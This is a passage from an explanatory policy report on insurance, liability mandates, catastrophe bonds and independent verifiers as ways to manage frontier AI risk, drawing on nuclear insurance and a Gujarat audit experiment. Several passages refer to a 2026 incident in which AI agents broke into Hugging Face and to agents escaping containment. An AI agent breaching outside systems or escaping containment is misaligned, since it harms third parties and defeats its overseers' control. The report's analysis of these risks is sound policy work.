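Anthropic's share offering, the largest in history, suggests that investors don't insist on this reassurance. The company told them it might face significant uninsured losses, but they still reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering. The shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and ended their first day 17 per cent higher. More insurance might have raised the price further.

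Investors might also mistake a policy for approval of the whole company. Tests of a customer service agent, for example, reveal little about how its developer contains unreleased models.

Insurers may have more influence over executives personally. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders when someone sues them over how they ran it, and leaders may value that protection even if their company is rich. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that this insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on AI controls. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, the insurer might sometimes be able to use the report to deny executives cover.

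This is a prediction, and the arrangement could backfire. An executive who might lose cover because of a written warning has a reason to discourage staff from writing one, much as lawyers discouraged written reports after cyberattacks. An insurer could reduce this problem by promising to maintain cover if executives investigated the warning promptly.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the insurance industry's most visible response was to debate what policies should cover. By October, Verisk was considering more optional exclusions, including for AI agents. In its letter, Marsh opposed broad exclusions but accepted that agents and autonomous decisions created "genuinely novel exposures." The breach can't explain the exclusions for generative AI, since ISO introduced its forms in January and insurers had filed many of their requests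 by midyear.

Exclusions that would have affected a victim like Hugging Face were still not widespread in cyber insurance by late 2026, according to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). A typical cyber policy covers unauthorized access to the customer's systems, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The AI developer's cyber policy might not cover an attack on someone else. Its errors and omissions policy, which covers failures in its professional services, would generally require an allegation that the developer did something wrong.

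The victim's insurer may therefore pay first, even though it has no contract with the developer and can't set conditions for the developer's tests. It can usually sue whoever was responsible to try to recover the money. That threat gives the developer a reason to improve its containment, but the pressure comes from liability law and would exist even if the developer had no insurer.

Stewarts also points out that a court might have to decide whether thousands of actions by agents count as one event or many. Suppose 1,000 separate actions each cause $30,000 of damage, and the developer has the $50 million policy from the first example, with its $1 million deductible. If the actions count as one event, the developer pays $1 million and the insurer pays $29 million. If each is a separate event with its own deductible, the developer pays the whole $30 million, because no single loss reaches $1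 million. An insurer that expected a court to count them separately would have little financial reason to prevent this kind of attack.

Neither Stewarts nor Hindustan Times describes an insurer that raised a developer's premium or required stronger containment because of the breach. Insurers may have done so privately, since the terms of these policies are usually confidential.

Lawsuits over harm from chatbots, including one against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have given insurers another reason to limit their cover. US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS, though there were few in 2021. Two of the ISO forms let insurers exclude bodily injury from generative AI. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury already, according to Digi24, so a company with both general liability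 and cyber insurance could still have to pay for a death itself.

Some insurers are adding cover for AI risks rather than excluding them. In March 2026, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling small businesses AI liability cover that includes some bodily injuries, such as a fall on a slippery floor caused by an AI-controlled air conditioning system. Such a claim is small and resembles accidents that insurers already understand. An insurer that excludes deaths linked to chatbots saves nothing when a developer prevents one. Covering those deaths would give it a reason to require better safeguards for users in crisis.

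## Can insurers influence risks too large to insure?

The largest specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million, so insurers have little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost far more. The US nuclear industry covers larger losses by sharing them among insurers and all its reactor operators, and several researchers want a similar system for AI.

### Why size and correlation defeat insurance

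An insurer prefers to cover many unrelated risks, because it can then predict its total claims even though it can't predict which customers will make them. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will average 10 claims a year and very rarely have more than 20.

Now suppose every business uses the same model, and a single fault in it would cause all the losses at once. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the fault appears. It would need $1 billion in reserve for a risk that might bring in $15 million a year in premiums.

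A single loss can also be too large to insure. Trout puts the biggest individual liability and property policies, such as those for airlines, in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but he estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover in total. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil.

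These are two of the standard obstacles to insurance. Leung and colleagues apply a list of criteria from 1982. Under those criteria, a risk is also harder to insure if losses aren't accidental, if the customer knows much more than the insurer, or if no premium is acceptable to both.

An insurer can itself be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay what it owes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with a $20 billion policy limit would owe an average of $20 million a year, but if it had only $5 billion in assets, it would lose an average of just $5 million. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would save society an average of $50 million a year but save this insurer only $2.5 million. Solvency rules can make an insurer hold enough money to pay up to its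 policy limit, but the insurer still bears none of the harm above that limit.

Insurers may also fail to charge for a disaster because they haven't imagined it. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

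Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they have recognized them. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. This suggests that insurers could put a usable price on the risk of an AI agent escaping, which they already discuss, but would charge nothing for a danger nobody had described.

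### Who pays for a nuclear accident?

US electricity companies at first largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability to the public for an accident and arranges the money for compensation in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures.

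| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective payments | All operators of large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if claims may exceed the first two layers | The same operators | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Harm above the cap | Victims, unless Congress provides relief | No fixed amount |

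The first three layers add up to just over $16 billion, with 95 reactors taking part. Originally, private insurers provided $60 million and the federal government promised another $500 million. The operators' own payments gradually replaced the federal promise, which effectively ended for large reactors in 1982, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

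The retrospective payments spread the cost equally among reactors, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, which leaves $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. In an essay on insurance and AI safety, Reddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. The payments do give operators a reason to watch one another, but they don't make the operator at fault pay more. An operator with one reactor would pay the same $100 million whether it caused the accident or was a thousand miles away. Operators have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing their own reactors.

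### Inspections and peer pressure

The private insurance comes from a single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). The Commission requires operators to buy as much coverage as ANI will sell. When ANI raised its maximum from $450 million to $500 million in 2024, the Commission raised the requirement to match, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC*.

ANI's engineers regularly inspect the sites and give operators reports and recommendations. ANI uses the inspections to calculate an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium. Trout cites research by John Gudgel showing that these ratings correlate with the Commission's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. This is good evidence that ANI can tell better-run plants from worse ones.

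The surcharge probably has little effect. ANI's average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so even a surcharge that doubled it would add only $1.1 million. An operator has more reason to care about the inspection because it may reveal a problem that could destroy the plant.

ANI may also have judged the danger better than the government. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, Trout reports. But insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, which may partly explain why their figure was closer.

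In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers paid about $71 million in public claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required every site to carry insurance for its own cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the electricity companies, provides this cover.

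NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practices among them. It normally keeps its findings private, but it once gave a company's board and the Commission warnings that managers had ignored. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose account Trout cites. INPO could therefore threaten the jobs of the people who made the decisions, which ANI's surcharge could not do.

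### How much credit do the insurers deserve?

Nuclear operators also answered to an unusually strong public regulator. The Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can order it to shut down. It required further safety measures after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. INPO's warnings were powerful partly because the Commission might act on them.

Every large US reactor had the same regulator, liability insurer and peer-review body, so researchers can't compare plants that had insurers' inspections with plants that didn't. ANI's ratings agree with the Commission's and INPO's, which suggests that its inspections are accurate, but also that the Commission and INPO would have found many of the same problems without it. The insurers' most distinctive contributions are probably NEIL's requirement that operators join INPO and the money that operators stand to lose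 together. These helped operators police one another, but they don't show that insurers could have made reactors safe without the Commission.

No US agency licenses frontier AI models in this way, so an AI insurer that copied ANI's inspections would be trying to do more than ANI has had to.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Price-Anderson cap also lets operators avoid paying for most of the damage from the worst accidents. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion in damage. If a US accident caused $200 billion in damage, the industry's layers would cover about $16 billion, leaving about $184 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year (an invented figure), the uncovered harm would average about $1.8 million per reactor each year, more than ANI charges to insure a typical one-reactor site.

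Arceneaux and colleagues write that the Act has met its objectives at "a negligible cost to the public." This is reasonable as a claim about government spending, since the federal promise to large reactors ended in 1982 and nobody has needed a bailout. But the claim leaves out the risk that the public still carries. Arceneaux and colleagues accept that a rare, severe accident could exceed the cover.

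However, few operators could pay $184 billion even if the law required it, so the cap spares an operator only the extra amount it could have paid before going bankrupt. Compulsory insurance and the shared payments may also give victims more than one bankrupt operator would. Trout uses this argument to recommend a cap for AI developers, set well above what they could pay themselves. He thinks raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less of the risky work without making them more careful. But if the public bears the harm above the cap, a reduction in that work might be the right result of making developers pay for the full risk.

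### Proposals for sharing AI losses

The proposals for AI differ in who would pay for a disaster and who could demand safety measures beforehand.

| Proposal | Who pays for a disaster | Who can set safety terms | Developer's remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for affordable losses | Insurers up to their limits, then the developer | Insurers | A lower premium and its own assets above the limit |
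| Shared liability | All frontier developers | Developers, if they create a body like INPO | Its own share and pressure from rivals |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the amount they put in | The body that runs a safety index | A lower yearly payment for a good rating |
| Three-tier federal system | Insurers, an industry pool and the government | Insurers and the agency that decides who qualifies | A lower premium and continued access to federal support |
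| Government insurer | The government | The agency, using experts' estimates of risk | A lower fee if experts think the risk has fallen |
| Backstop like the one for terrorism | Insurers and the government | Insurers, and the government if it attaches conditions | A premium that reflects only the insurers' part of the loss |

Weil would leave insurers to price the harms that private capital can pay for, which he calls the "insurable layer." For larger harms, he would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold insurers liable for false assessments, and have public officials monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear reactor operators do for nuclear accidents.

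The order in which developers pay would affect their incentives to be safe. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets does $150 billion of harm, and there are four other developers. If all five split the bill equally, the one at fault pays $30 billion, which is $20 billion less than it could have lost alone. If it must first pay everything it has, it loses $50 billion and each of the others pays $25 billion. Both arrangements give the other developers a reason to care about its safety, but the equal split weakens its own incentive to prevent harm, while the second arrangement does not.

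The rivals would also need some way to act on that concern. INPO could inspect nuclear plants partly because most electricity companies served separate areas, so they didn't compete for customers. Frontier developers do compete, so they would be reluctant to show one another unreleased models, and might use an inspection to delay a rival's product. Another difficulty, raised by Reddy, is that a court can usually trace radiation to a reactor but may struggle to trace a biological attack through several steps to one AI model.

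Weil has another proposal for making developers pay before a catastrophe bankrupts them. Courts would award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. If an escaped agent did $30 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, a court might add $100 million in punitive damages.

Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts would be guessing at such probabilities and that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety.

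### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a version for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and a developer would pay them a high yearly return for leaving it at risk. After a disaster that met the bond's terms, the money would go to pay for the harm. (Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.)

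The bond must define a disaster precisely, and each of the three main types of trigger has a weakness. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but an AI agent could shut down a power grid without meeting that definition. A threshold for total AI losses across the industry would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because a careless rival could set off the trigger. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and paying it out only after a court confirms liability.

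Investors would rely on a safety index instead of inspecting developers themselves. An industry group or standards body would compile the index from independent evaluations and audits, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher return. That body would therefore have much of the influence that insurers have elsewhere. If developers controlled it, they might agree on lenient ratings.

Reti and Weil assume investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year and demand 10 to 14 per cent in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is no more than the private insurance at a single nuclear site, but they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

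The incentive would also be small at first. A developer that halved its $10 million payment would save $5 million a year, only a third of the $15 million cost of the containment measure in the earlier example. Investors, whose money would be at risk, could also discipline developers, since they might refuse to buy bonds from one they distrusted. But if developers did not have to carry cover, that refusal would show the investors' concern without stopping any tests.

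### The government as insurer of last resort

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a federal system with three tiers. Frontier developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance would cover the most extreme events. The proposal draws on Price-Anderson, under which nuclear operators share large losses, but its pool would instead share the smaller, frequent losses that insurers can learn most from. If the pool divided those costs equally, careful developers would help pay for the losses of careless ones. The government could counter this by refusing federal support to developers that ignored its safety criteria.

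*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a bargain in which a government promises in advance to cover extreme losses and can ask for security measures, disclosure or payments in return. The promise could also keep private insurers from suddenly leaving the market after a disaster, as many did with terrorism coverage after the 2001 attacks.

Congress brought insurers back to the terrorism market with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002. Under the act, the government shares extreme losses with the private sector, and total insured payments are capped at $100 billion a year. Weil says Congress could choose a cap that matched the danger from AI. But TRIA mainly solved a shortage of insurance. An office owner who buys terrorism cover can do little to stop terrorists, while an AI developer decides how dangerous its tests are. If the government took over most of the loss without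 charging for it or attaching conditions, the developer's insurer would have less reason to demand containment.

Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them according to risk. He wrote this as an independent researcher, before he joined AIUC. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. If the government thought a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the fee would be $1 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $500 million, enough to justify precautions that private insurers would not pay for.

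An agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including developers, would estimate its likelihood in a yearly survey. Since nobody could check most of the answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, experts then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as each expects most others to do the same. To prevent developers from lowering their own fees, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

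The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more money to those with many contributors. Under the standard version of the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would give developers a reason to support research that helped all of them, though they could abuse the formula by secretly agreeing to fund one another's projects.

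Trout acknowledges that both methods need more testing. His scheme would also depend on the survey covering each developer's precautions. He points out that the federal nuclear program set its fees by a reactor's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. A fee based only on computing power would encourage smaller models but not better containment. No government could compensate anyone after human extinction, so the fee would tax that risk rather than insure against it.

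### Do ordinary precautions prevent disasters?

Weil thinks the security, containment and monitoring that insurers encourage would also reduce the risks they will never cover. He cites the Hugging Face breach, in which containment failed in a way that could also lead to much worse harm.

Containment is an example of this overlap. If a developer blocks an agent's route to outside networks, the barrier works whether the agent would have done $30 million of damage or $30 billion. An insurer that pays for the smaller accident therefore has a reason to require a barrier that also protects against the larger one.

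The overlap is weaker when preventing a disaster takes an extra step. In the earlier example of a $50 million policy, the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year for escapes. It might ask for a $200,000 network filter that halved the chance of an escape. It would not pay for a second, $10 million barrier that mattered only when an unusually capable agent got past the filter, even though that agent might do the most harm.

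The argument can fail completely for biological misuse. Suppose an insurer covers losses from a model's false statements, and the developer makes the model's answers to laboratory questions more accurate. Claims from ordinary users should fall, but the model could also give better help to someone making a biological weapon. Precautions against that misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests or restricting who can make them, would do little to reduce ordinary errors. Trout expects insurers to exclude biological catastrophes wherever the law allows. An insurer with that exclusion could lower a developer's premium for an improvement that made a biological attack more likely.

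## Should developers be required to carry insurance?

A law could forbid insurers from excluding biological catastrophes and make developers buy far more cover than they carry now. As Weil points out, US drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause. The argument for treating frontier developers the same way is that they spend too little on safety, that they won't buy enough insurance unless the law makes them, and that insurers with money at stake will judge safety better than other overseers would.

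### Do developers spend too little on safety?

Weil and Trout agree that developers spend too little but give different reasons. Weil emphasizes that developers are judgment-proof. The largest harms from AI would cost far more than a developer's assets would fetch in a court-ordered sale, and he argues that damages above that value "deter nothing."

Trout asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He is less confident about start-ups, whose main assets are their algorithms, brands and staff. Algorithms and brands are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a competitor because California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid it. In 2025 he counted Anthropic among the start-ups, when it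 was valued at about $60 billion. It raised $118 billion in 2026 and now looks more like the large companies, although it has also committed to spending very large sums on computing.

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the disaster each side has in mind. Alphabet could pay for $20 billion of harm, but no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil uses as a comparison.

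For the largest developers, Trout thinks competition and overconfidence matter more than a lack of assets. Overconfidence is especially dangerous when several developers could release similar models, because the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to release first.

What an insurance mandate could achieve depends on why developers underspend on safety. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and a $5 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the developer's expected losses by $10 million a year. If the developer were fully insured and its premium fully reflected the lower risk, it would save the same $10 million, so insurance would add no incentive if the developer already judged the risk correctly.

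Now suppose the developer is overconfident and puts the chance at 0.2 per cent. It doesn't take the precaution, because it expects to save only $2 million. An insurer that estimated the chance at 1 per cent would offer a $10 million discount, which would give the developer a reason to take the precaution even if it thought the insurer's estimate was too high.

A $2 billion policy would cover less than half a per cent of the harm from a $500 billion disaster. For the richest developers, who could pay that much themselves, a mandate of that size is useful mainly if insurers judge risk better than the developers do. It would have more effect on a start-up with $500 million in assets, which would have to pay through its premium for another $1.5 billion of harm that it could otherwise ignore.

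### Would they buy enough cover anyway?

According to Trout, insurance brokers expect developers' and businesses' existing policies to cover most of the kinds of harm AI has caused so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. But he says these policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions, together with limits on what the insurer will pay for a single claim, leave catastrophes largely uninsured.

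Weil doubts that developers will fill this gap voluntarily, because they have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay. But Hindustan Times reported that, according to Testudo's chief executive, the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover. If that is right, the immediate problem is that insurers offer too little cover, and requiring developers to buy it wouldn't solve that. Demand also depends on price, and a developer that wants cover at 1 per cent of the policy limit might not want it at 10 per cent.

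A mandate could still encourage insurers to offer more coverage, because the whole industry would have to buy it. Trout adds that it would make loss prevention a safer investment for insurers, since a developer that became less risky couldn't then drop its insurance.

Requiring insurance would also make conditions of coverage much more powerful. Losing a $50 million policy means little to a rich developer today. If the law barred developers from operating without insurance, an insurer could demand stronger containment and expect developers to comply. The insurer would then have something close to the power to license developers, so the law would need to specify whether a developer could appeal a refusal of coverage.

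### Would insurers judge safety better?

Weil argues that insurers can be trusted because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. This works well for car insurance, where claims arrive constantly, but more slowly for rare accidents. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, its insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. An insurer that charged half the right price could look profitable for a decade while taking customers from more careful competitors.

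Schwarcz and Wolff, whose research on cyber insurance found little improvement in security, write that AI insurers would not necessarily ask for the right safeguards. They say experts agree on little beyond the broad value of audits, transparency, testing and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Insurers may therefore require symbolic measures that help in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But a government can make every company report its risks and accidents, while an insurer can demand this only of its customers. California introduced some of these requirements in 2025 with a transparency law, SB 53. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer mandatory reporting to stricter liability because the information would help both governments and insurers find out what works.

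This is a good argument for requiring reports, but a weak one against also requiring insurance. A better objection to a mandate is that it could create a large market for careless insurers. Trout agrees this could happen, and thinks it depends on how legislators write the law.

### Trout's two designs

Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve very little with one that he thinks could work. (His employer, AIUC, could gain business from a mandate.)

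| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, including small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude harms such as biological attacks or infrastructure failures |
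| Who can provide cover | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Insurers with a strong financial rating, but no captive owned by a single developer |
| Main weakness | Little effect on safety | Insurers may refuse to sell |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate. Uncertainty about AI would push prices up, but insurers would also be under pressure to lower them to win customers and collect claims data. Without a minimum financial rating, weaker insurers might charge too little for risks they couldn't afford. Most insurers would do some initial analysis and then wait to see what claims arrived.

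The largest developers would avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurers they own. Captives would do little to correct the developers' overconfidence or make them resist competitive pressure. Outside insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if it didn't, a catastrophe would be one small part of a policy with a low limit. One industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst add the subject to the duties of someone already busy.

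The narrow mandate would make catastrophic risk the insurer's main business. With only a few customers and up to $2 billion at stake on each, the insurer could afford to hire specialists and inspect often. Because captives would be banned, someone outside the developer would have to examine its safety measures.

Trout may undervalue how much insurers would learn from the frequent claims that the broad design would produce. A policy covering only catastrophes might produce no claims for decades. He leaves out ordinary accidents because dissatisfied customers already give developers a reason to prevent them. This doesn't address victims of smaller accidents who aren't customers, but a large developer could usually afford to compensate them without insurance.

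The narrow mandate would also fully cover only the smaller catastrophes. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A $2 billion policy could pay for an incident just above that threshold but only 1 per cent of a $200 billion disaster.

### What $2 billion of cover would cost

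After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that catastrophic AI cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but he expects insurers to stop offering cover above about $500 million, so nobody knows what a policy that large would cost.

Premiums this large could influence a frontier developer in a way that today's can't. In the earlier containment example, if the premium on a $2 billion policy fully reflected the reduced risk, the developer would save $15 million a year, which is what the measure costs. If better evidence about containment also persuaded the insurer to charge less for uncertainty, the savings would exceed the cost.

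The premium would leave the insurer ample margin to do this. If it thought the chance of paying out the full $2 billion was 1 per cent a year, its expected annual claims would be $20 million. At least $100 million of the premium would therefore cover uncertainty, expenses, profit and the cost of keeping $2 billion available.

Anthropic could pay $200 million with little more than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A new company with $100 million in yearly revenue couldn't pay even the lower figure. Weil says an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums that reflect its risks. He thinks the system is working if an unaffordable premium forces a developer to slow down or change course.

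His reasoning holds if the price is high because the developer is dangerous, but not if insurers refuse to cover anyone because they don't understand the technology or can't spare the capital. A careful developer would then have to stop along with a careless one. Trout says that halting AI development because nobody would sell insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory."

### Making someone sell the insurance

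Trout would prefer to encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it could be cheaper than an ordinary insurer. If developers refused, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which makes insurers share the coverage of customers they would rather avoid. He sees the nuclear pool, American Nuclear Insurers, as a precedent.

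A small mutual would need a lot of money before it started. If five developers each paid it $160 million a year, it would collect $800 million in its first year, and a single $2 billion claim would leave it $1.2 billion short. To cover that gap, each member would have to put in another $240 million in advance, or the mutual would have to buy reinsurance. If two members had the same containment flaw and both lost control of an agent, claims could reach $4 billion.

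A mutual with five members is much like a captive that competitors share. The mutual is better because the other four members would lose money if one was careless, which would give them a reason to insist on inspections. But they would also have a reason to set standards that all of them could easily meet.

A compulsory pool of insurers would avoid that conflict, but most of its members would know little about AI and wouldn't want the business. They might set a high price and pass any remaining losses to their other customers. The pool would need its own specialists, like the nuclear pool's engineers, before it could do much to improve safety.

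Legislators could also start with a lower limit and raise it when insurers offered more, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. An AI rule might start at a few hundred million dollars, an amount Trout thinks some insurers would cover. This would avoid stopping the whole industry, but it would let insurers decide how much cover the law required, and they might have little reason to offer more.

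### Who should hire the safety assessor?

Several proposals would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) examine developers' safety measures. An IVO is a private body, licensed by the government, that certifies that AI developers meet safety goals. The government would set the goals, and competing IVOs would work out how to test for them. If an IVO did its job badly, the government could revoke its license.

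Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets," and Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance." Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and can't update detailed rules quickly enough. Fathom (2026) called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in its statement on the FRONTIER Act.

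Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs would have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients, and developers could look for the most lenient one. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The problem would be worse if certification also protected developers from lawsuits, because they would want to spend as little as possible to pass the test.

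A government could punish lenient IVOs, but it would need enough expertise to recognize leniency. Weil argues that a government with this expertise would have less need for private verifiers. Weil somewhat overstates the problem, since checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it.

He would require developers to carry insurance and give the job to their insurers. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or an independent firm, and would lose money if those it hired missed a danger. But developers would choose and pay their insurers too, so a lenient insurer could attract customers just as a lenient IVO could. It might be years before a serious accident exposed that leniency.

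### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required certain polluting factories to have private firms audit their emissions every year. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, so the two groups should have been similar at the start.

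For the selected factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard.

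The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop. They had a reason to clean up because an honest report could lead the regulator to punish them.

This strongly supports Weil's criticism of IVOs, but it supports his solution less strongly because the researchers got more honest audits without involving an insurer. Governments could try something similar by assigning IVOs to developers and paying the IVOs from a fund that all developers contribute to.

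The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeated measurements may have been essential, and they would be harder to arrange for AI. A second technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two experts might examine the same test environment and disagree about whether an agent could escape. The table compares an assessor's incentives under five arrangements.

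| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor risks by being too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVOs as Weil describes them | The developer | The developer | Its license and reputation |
| Competing insurers | The developer | The developer, through its premium | Claims up to the policy limit |
| One mutual or compulsory pool | The law leaves no choice | Developers, through their premiums | Claims that its members share |
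| IVOs assigned as in Gujarat | A public body, at random | A central fund | Its license, and bonuses for accuracy |
| Government auditors | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Its reputation and public trust |

Governments could, for example, set up a compulsory insurance pool to cover losses and have a public body assign the inspectors. The developer would then have no say in who inspected it, and the pool would have a financial reason to complain if the inspections were poor.

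### What laws and bills require so far

Legislators have made more progress toward requiring verification than requiring insurance. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain a licensed IVO if, over the previous three years, they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have a right to see the developer's records and systems, and would have to report to the government and the developer at least every six months. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is more than the estimated premium for a $2 billion insurance policy.

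The US House of Representatives bill partly addresses the conflict of interest. It would require the Commerce Department to write independence rules for IVOs, and an IVO could lose its license if models it had verified proved unsafe. But the bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct. The "accountability" that Fathom praises would therefore come mostly from the threat of losing a license.

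Weil says an amendment could add insurance to the bill, but the amendment would have to be substantial. He wants verifiers to be liable for false assessments, which conflicts with the bill's legal protection. The requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry could also rule out Trout's mutual, since developers would own it.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, the other sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January, it will have to be reintroduced in a Congress where Democrats control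 both chambers.

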